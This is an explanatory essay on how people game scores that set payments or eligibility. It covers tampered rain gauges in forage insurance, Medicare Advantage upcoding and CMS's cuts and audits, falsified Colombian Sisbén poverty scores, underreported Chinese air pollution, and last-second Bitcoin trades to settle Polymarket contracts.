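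Producers changed their land use to take advantage of the forage insurance plan. One paid about $1.8 million to leave a federal conservation contract, enrolled more than 7,000 acres in the plan and received about $3.6 million for 2017. In one state, producers collected nearly $5.9 million on land with no history of growing annual forage.

The audit's total of $34 million for two states is a misleading measure of the problem because it includes money that producers were owed. It covers everything they received under the plan except the overpayment blamed on tampered gauges. The auditors couldn't calculate the excess because nobody had worked out the correct values. The effect of the productivity factor alone is firmer, with sampled producers in Colorado and New Mexico receiving over $2.5 million more than they would have if the factor had been limited to 100 percent. The agency imposed that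 limit in both states from 2018, and a new method with separate values for different parts of each state took effect for 2020.

Subsidies encourage this kind of selection even when every premium is priced correctly and the holder has no private knowledge of the weather. Suppose a policy pays out an average of $10 an acre each year and the premium is also $10, of which the holder pays half. The holder then gains an average of $5 an acre each year. Raising the productivity factor from 100 to 150 percent increases that gain to $7.50. Keeping the factor at 100 percent but insuring months with more erratic rain, where the average payout and premium might both be $20, increases it from $5 to $10.

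In their 2020 contractor review, Coble and colleagues recommended narrowing these choices in the pasture plan. They proposed limiting the productivity factor to between 80 and 120 percent, and raising the minimum share of insured value in any chosen interval from 10 to 25 percent, so that nobody could spread cover over more than eight months. They also advised excluding counties where the premium for any interval exceeded half the insured value, which happens mostly in very dry places.

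Coble and colleagues also found that 70 to 90 percent of policies had a claim, often a small one that returned only part of the premium. They suggested lowering the maximum coverage from 90 to 80 percent and paying more in extreme droughts. The lower maximum would also have made slight tampering less profitable. The partly blocked gauges in the earlier example, which lowered a normal season's index to 85, would not have triggered a policy with 80 percent coverage. But a rancher would also have received no payment when rainfall really was 15 percent short, and larger payments in extreme droughts would have increased the reward for blocking a gauge completely.

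The agency has adopted little of this. The pasture plan's ranges for coverage and the productivity factor are unchanged, and the new cap on January and February leaves most choices of months open. Some of that freedom may be worth keeping, because the months that matter for forage can differ between farms in the same county, as Coble and colleagues noted. Fixing the months for everyone would stop ranchers from picking the most profitable ones, but it would also insure some ranchers against drought in the wrong months for their forage.

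## Statistical studies of scores that decide money or rewards

A rancher who blocks a rain gauge with silicone leaves physical evidence, but a diagnosis entered to raise a payment looks like any other diagnosis. When a score draws on millions of such records, researchers have to look for gaming in patterns across the whole data set. They compare the records with an estimate of what they would have looked like if nobody had gained by changing them, so their conclusions are only as reliable as that estimate.

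### Diagnoses that set a health plan's income

A Medicare Advantage plan submits the diagnoses that help to set its own income. For each member, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, pays approximately

**base rate × (weight for age and sex + weights for recorded conditions) × (1 − coding cut)**

CMS estimates the weights from spending on patients in traditional Medicare. The government mostly pays doctors there for each service, and a diagnosis rarely changes the fee, so they have little reason to record every condition. A plan that records them all is overpaid even if every code is accurate. Suppose that 10 in 100 patients have a condition that adds $4,000 a year to the cost of care, and that doctors in traditional Medicare record it for eight of them. The model spreads the cost of the two missed cases over the 92 patients without the code. It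 therefore adds about $87 to the payment for every patient and a further $3,913 for each recorded case. A plan with 100 similar patients that records all ten cases receives about $47,800 for a condition that costs it $40,000.

Comparing average scores in private Medicare plans and traditional Medicare wouldn't reveal inflated scores, because private plans may attract healthier people. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) instead followed the average score of everyone in a market, in private plans or not, as the plans gained members. For example, suppose that everyone in a county starts in traditional Medicare with an average score of 1.00. Then 40 percent of them, who are healthier than average at 0.90, join plans that inflate their scores to 0.99. Those who stay average 1.07, so the plans' members still look healthier. But the county's average has risen to 1.036, although nobody's health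 has changed. Dividing the rise by the 40 percent who moved gives 0.09, which is the inflation per member. The method fails if plans grow fastest where people are getting sicker for other reasons.

Geruso and Layton estimated that members of private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The highest figures came from physician-owned insurers, according to the University of Texas summary *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (UT News, 2015). Geruso and Layton suggest that insurers want more intense coding than independent doctors have reason to supply, and that common ownership removes this conflict.

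Their estimate measures the gap between two ways of recording, so it includes both invented diagnoses and real illnesses that doctors with traditional recording habits failed to note. Both cost the government the same, because the payment model is based on those habits. But the distinction matters to patients, who might benefit from a correct diagnosis, and to prosecutors, who have to prove that a claim was false.

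### Three attempts to stop upcoding

The bluntest remedy is a uniform cut to plans' risk scores, meant to offset inflated coding. Federal law requires a cut of at least 5.9 percent, and CMS applied that minimum for 2026. The table shows how the cut affects plans that inflate their scores by different amounts, where 100 is the payment a plan would have received if it had recorded diagnoses as traditional Medicare does.

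| Inflation of scores | Payment without the cut | Payment with the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.1 |
| 6% | 106 | 99.7 |
| 16% | 116 | 109.2 |

The cut roughly cancels score inflation at the bottom of Geruso and Layton's range, but it leaves plans that code like doctors in traditional Medicare underpaid and the most aggressive coders overpaid. It also hardly changes the incentive to add a code. In the earlier illustration, a condition that brought a plan $3,600 a year would still bring $3,388.

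CMS has also revised the model itself, phasing in the new version from 2024 and using it in full for 2026. The new version removes more than 2,000 diagnosis codes from payment, including those for angina. It also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, so a plan gains nothing by recording the more severe form. This is close to what Geruso recommended in 2015, when he told UT News that regulators should give less weight to the conditions most open to manipulation. In the Kenyan experiment, however, dropping the inputs that were easiest to game sometimes threw away useful information, and a plan that treats many patients with a dropped condition now gets nothing extra for them. Average scores could fall under the new model even if plans upcode as much as before, because the same records produce different scores under different weights.

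The remaining safeguard is to audit medical records and recover money paid for diagnoses that the records don't support. How much an audit deters depends on whether CMS can extrapolate by applying the error rate in a sample to the whole plan. Suppose auditors check 200 members of a plan with 100,000 and find an average overpayment of $500. The plan repays $50 million with extrapolation but only $100,000, or 0.2 percent of that, without it. CMS issued a rule in 2023 that allowed extrapolation for payments from 2018 onwards, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in September 2025. At the start of 2026, CMS planned to audit every eligible contract each year but had no settled right to extrapolate from the results.

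Companies now sell AI software that searches medical records for diagnoses a plan could submit, and CMS said in 2025 that its audits would use AI to flag diagnoses the record doesn't support. Geruso and Layton's estimate predates today's language models, so it doesn't measure their effect. The same method could measure that effect if some plans adopted the tools earlier than others, but it still couldn't separate newly found illness from invented illness. Some tools also write the doctor's note. Auditors check whether that note supports the diagnosis code, and if one program drafted both, the two will agree whether or not the patient has the condition.

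### A jump at 47 in Colombia

Medicare's payment rises with every added condition, so upcoding doesn't cluster at any particular score, as manipulation does around a cut-off. In the 1990s, Colombia introduced the Sisbén, a system for rationing social programmes by a poverty score from 0 for the poorest to 100. The score was based on interviews that municipal officials ran about housing, utilities, education, family and income. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied records from 1994 to 2003 covering about 18 million people in urban areas.

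Camacho and Conover looked for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases just on the favourable side of a line, which here was a score of 47. Living conditions vary gradually, so almost as many families should score just above the line as just below it. To compare municipalities, they calculated the jump at the line by taking the share of interviews within three points below it, subtracting the share within three points above it, and dividing by three. If those shares were 12 percent and 6 percent, the jump would be 2 percentage points.

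Even when scores are honest, slightly different numbers fall on either side of 47 if the distribution slopes there, so the researchers needed a comparison. They applied the same formula to answers from national household surveys conducted in 1993, 1997 and 2003. Nobody gained a benefit by answering these surveys, and the distribution of scores was smooth at 47 in all three. The distribution of official scores was also smooth there until 1997. From 1998, the number of official scores dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew until 2003. The government had given municipal officials the formula some time after July 1997.

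Camacho and Conover also tested explanations other than manipulation. They counted how many of the formula's roughly 16 billion combinations of answers lead to each score, and found that the formula itself doesn't produce a jump. If the recession of 1999 had caused the pattern by making families poorer, the 2003 survey should have shown it too, but it didn't. The mix of neighbourhoods stayed about the same, so the pattern didn't come from officials learning to interview in poorer ones.

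The individual records gave more direct evidence. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. All had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people in batches with suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them scored below 47. When they recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the originals, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers rather than the final number.

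Those 45,000 people don't add to the jump at 47, because their score of 31 is far below it. Bunching therefore reveals only manipulation that puts scores just below 47. Camacho and Conover compared the whole distribution with the surveys and roughly estimated that three million people had false scores, a number equal to a third of the people who should have qualified.

Local politicians had a motive to manipulate scores, since a family that gained health insurance might vote for them in return. Before the formula came out, many people believed that an interview alone made them eligible, and the number of interviews surged around the mayoral elections of 1994 and 1997. Later, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer. In the six months before an election, a one-standard-deviation increase in political competition was associated with a 0.18-standard-deviation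 increase in the jump, with no detectable increase at other times. The jump was slightly smaller in places with more newspaper readers or community organisations, though richer and better-run towns may also have more of both.

Bunching alone would not have shown that officials were responsible. In Georgia, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found similar bunching at a welfare cut-off and traced it to households.

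### What Colombia's redesigns achieved

Colombia began a second version of the Sisbén in 2003, with new questions and a secret formula. The new version dropped reported income, which was easy to falsify, and relied most on the official grade of the family's housing. The government also added checks on the data and restricted interviews during election campaigns. According to a 2010 policy note from the Universidad de los Andes, this version was more resistant to manipulation, but there were signs that people had begun to manipulate the housing grade. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear how much secrecy contributed to the improvement.

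A third version replaced the housing grade with other indicators, and each programme set its own cut-off. The *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), from the national council for economic and social policy (CONPES), still described the register as outdated and manipulated. By then the national planning department calculated the scores, although mayors' offices still carried out the interviews. Calculating scores in the capital protects the formula but does little to prevent manipulation of the answers that go into it.

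The planning department (DNP) says the fourth version records the location of each home and captures the answers digitally. It also sorts people into four groups, A to D, instead of publishing a score from 0 to 100 (DNP 2021). The groups don't remove the incentive to manipulate near a cutoff, because each programme still has to set one.

The score had some value even though it was manipulated. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012), in *El SISBEN como mecanismo de focalización individual del régimen subsidiado en salud*, judged that the original version had targeted health subsidies acceptably in both 1997 and 2003. A score can misclassify millions of people and still direct more money to the poor than having no score would. Some false scores may also have done no harm. Camacho and Conover point out that if officials had moved needy families below the eligibility line, this would have improved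 welfare, although favours for political supporters probably would not.

### Pollution readings before and after automation

Chinese city officials were judged on their air pollution readings but were not paid according to them. VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020) explains that the central government set targets with incentives attached, and local governments reported their own progress. A false reading could therefore improve an official's standing, much as a false poverty score could help a Colombian mayor.

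Until about 2012, cities reported how many "Blue Sky Days" they had, meaning days with pollution below a set level. According to ABFER's conference slides *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), Ghanem and Zhang found in 2014 that readings bunched at that cut-off, an early sign of manipulation. The government then built a network of about 1,500 automated stations.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) compared readings of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, from just before and after each city automated its monitoring. Weather and factory output change from day to day, but there is no reason to expect them to jump on the date an office changes its equipment, and different cities switched on different dates. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings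 were right, the old ones were about 26 percent too low.

Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities, which supports the view that tampering explains a large part of the 35 percent jump. Automatic monitors could also have caused a jump by reading higher than the old methods, but that would have raised readings in rich and poor cities alike. The difference between cities doesn't show exactly how much of the jump came from tampering and how much from the equipment.

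Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, and Greenstone and colleagues note that such searches strongly predict purchases. Residents had apparently been buying too little protection because the false readings led them to believe the air was cleaner than it was.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 working paper, studies the outside companies that China assigns to look after its automated air pollution monitoring stations. After local business deals with the assigned company, pollution readings at nearby stations fell and officials took fewer enforcement actions against polluting firms in the area. The paper interprets this as capture of the monitor. Cleaner air would also lead to lower readings and fewer enforcement actions, so this interpretation depends on the timing of the deals and on ruling out real improvements in air quality.

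### Pushing the price of Bitcoin for ten seconds

Some traders on Polymarket can change the result they bet on from a keyboard, whereas the gamblers suspected of heating a thermometer in Paris needed physical access to it. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin at the end of the five minutes is at or above the price at the start, and nothing otherwise. Until August 2026, it settled on a single closing price, which an outside service calculated from many exchanges. A trader who held the contract could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, push the price up to at least its starting level, and collect the $1.

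*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch on 12 February 2026. A typical five-minute period had about 105,000 one-dollar contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin trading on Binance. Manipulation could be worthwhile even with such small bets, because the price usually moved by only about 0.07 percent in five minutes and a manipulator's push to the price had to last only until the close.

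After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50 percent relative to the rest of the period. The rise was almost four times as large when the contract was close to even odds, which happened in about 6 percent of periods. About a quarter of the price movement in those periods, and a tenth in the others, then reversed within ten seconds. Real news about Bitcoin would have moved the price for longer.

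Dai and colleagues labelled a period as manipulated if its final burst of trading, relative to its usual trading, was among the largest tenth. When the burst in these periods favoured a side with at most a 10 percent chance, that side won 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal periods. This comparison exaggerates the effect of manipulation because people who buy heavily on real news also tend to back the winning side, and normal periods by definition lack such bursts. Most of the price movement also didn't reverse, even in close contests, so some of the late trading may have been informed.

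Hedging could also explain the surge, since dealers who have sold contracts may buy Bitcoin to protect themselves. Dai and colleagues argue that a dealer has almost nothing to hedge when the outcome is nearly certain, and that hedging would build up during the five minutes instead of arriving at the end. Their first argument is weaker for contests near even odds, where a dealer has a lot to hedge and where the surge was largest.

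The study also classifies 821 of about 243,000 accounts as manipulators and estimates that together they made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. It counted an account as a manipulator if the account traded in at least five of those periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Some accounts would pass that test by luck, and choosing accounts by profit guarantees that the group looks profitable. A fairer test would choose the accounts using half of the periods and measure their profits in the other half.

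### What changed when Polymarket averaged the price

A change in the contract provided stronger evidence. On 14 August 2026, after a week of using a 30-second average price to settle the contract, Polymarket switched to a 60-second average. If Bitcoin is 0.03 percent short of the threshold, a trader who tries to move the price only in the last ten seconds must now move it by 0.18 percent, because those seconds make up a sixth of the average. The table compares two periods under the old rule with one under the new rule.

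| | February to April, single price | May to August, single price | August to October, 60-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra net trading in the last ten seconds | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Extra trading in close contests compared with others | 3.9 times | 3.3 times | No clear difference |
| Wins by outsiders that a late burst backed | 34.2% | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Wins by outsiders in normal periods | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

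Outsiders are sides that the market gave a chance of 10 percent or less. Under the new rule, Dai and colleagues measured that chance 60 seconds before the close instead of 10, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. That choice doesn't affect the finding that the extra trading in close contests disappeared. The disappearance is the best sign that traders had been pushing the price to win bets, because a general decline in trading would not have affected close contests so much more than the rest.

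The suspected manipulators' profits in manipulated periods also fell, from $7.4 million in the 79 days before the switch to $8,000 in the 79 days after it began. Some decline was inevitable, because a group chosen for its past profits will include traders who had merely been lucky. Bloomberg's July report on the study may also have discouraged some traders. Dai and colleagues found little sign that traders had begun to spread their pushes over the full minute.

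A longer contract seems to have a similar effect. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same kind of closing price, but its launch raised late trading on Binance by only about 7 percent, and the price didn't reverse afterwards. Over fifteen minutes, Bitcoin has more time to move so far from the contract's threshold price that pushing it back would cost too much.

### Thresholds, intermediaries and automation

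Gaming is easiest to detect at a threshold, because cases bunch on one side of it or activity surges when the result is close. The published evidence is therefore skewed toward threshold rules. Gaming a smooth rule such as Medicare's can cost billions without causing any bunching, and researchers could measure its effect only because private plans happened to grow faster in some places than in others. Finding no jump in the data is therefore weak evidence that people are reporting honestly.

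In Medicare, Colombia and China, intermediaries who handled the records, rather than the people whose condition the scores described, often changed the scores, and they gained money, votes or approval by doing so. A patient doesn't receive the plan's extra income, and a Colombian family may not have known that an official had lowered its score. Checks on patients or households would have missed much of this manipulation, but patterns across many records, such as a shared supervisor or an insurer with unusually high scores, pointed to the intermediaries.

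Automation helped where the weak point was a person copying down a number, as in China's old monitoring system. It gave no protection on Polymarket, where settlement was already automatic and combined data from many exchanges. The traders changed the real price for a few seconds, and the system recorded that price correctly.

Statistical patterns are also more useful for correcting a rule than for recovering money. Suppose a survey predicts 1,000 families just below a poverty line and the register contains 2,000. About half of the registered scores are false, but the count doesn't show which half. A government that removed all 2,000 families would cut off about as many eligible families as ineligible ones. To tell them apart, it would have to visit their homes.
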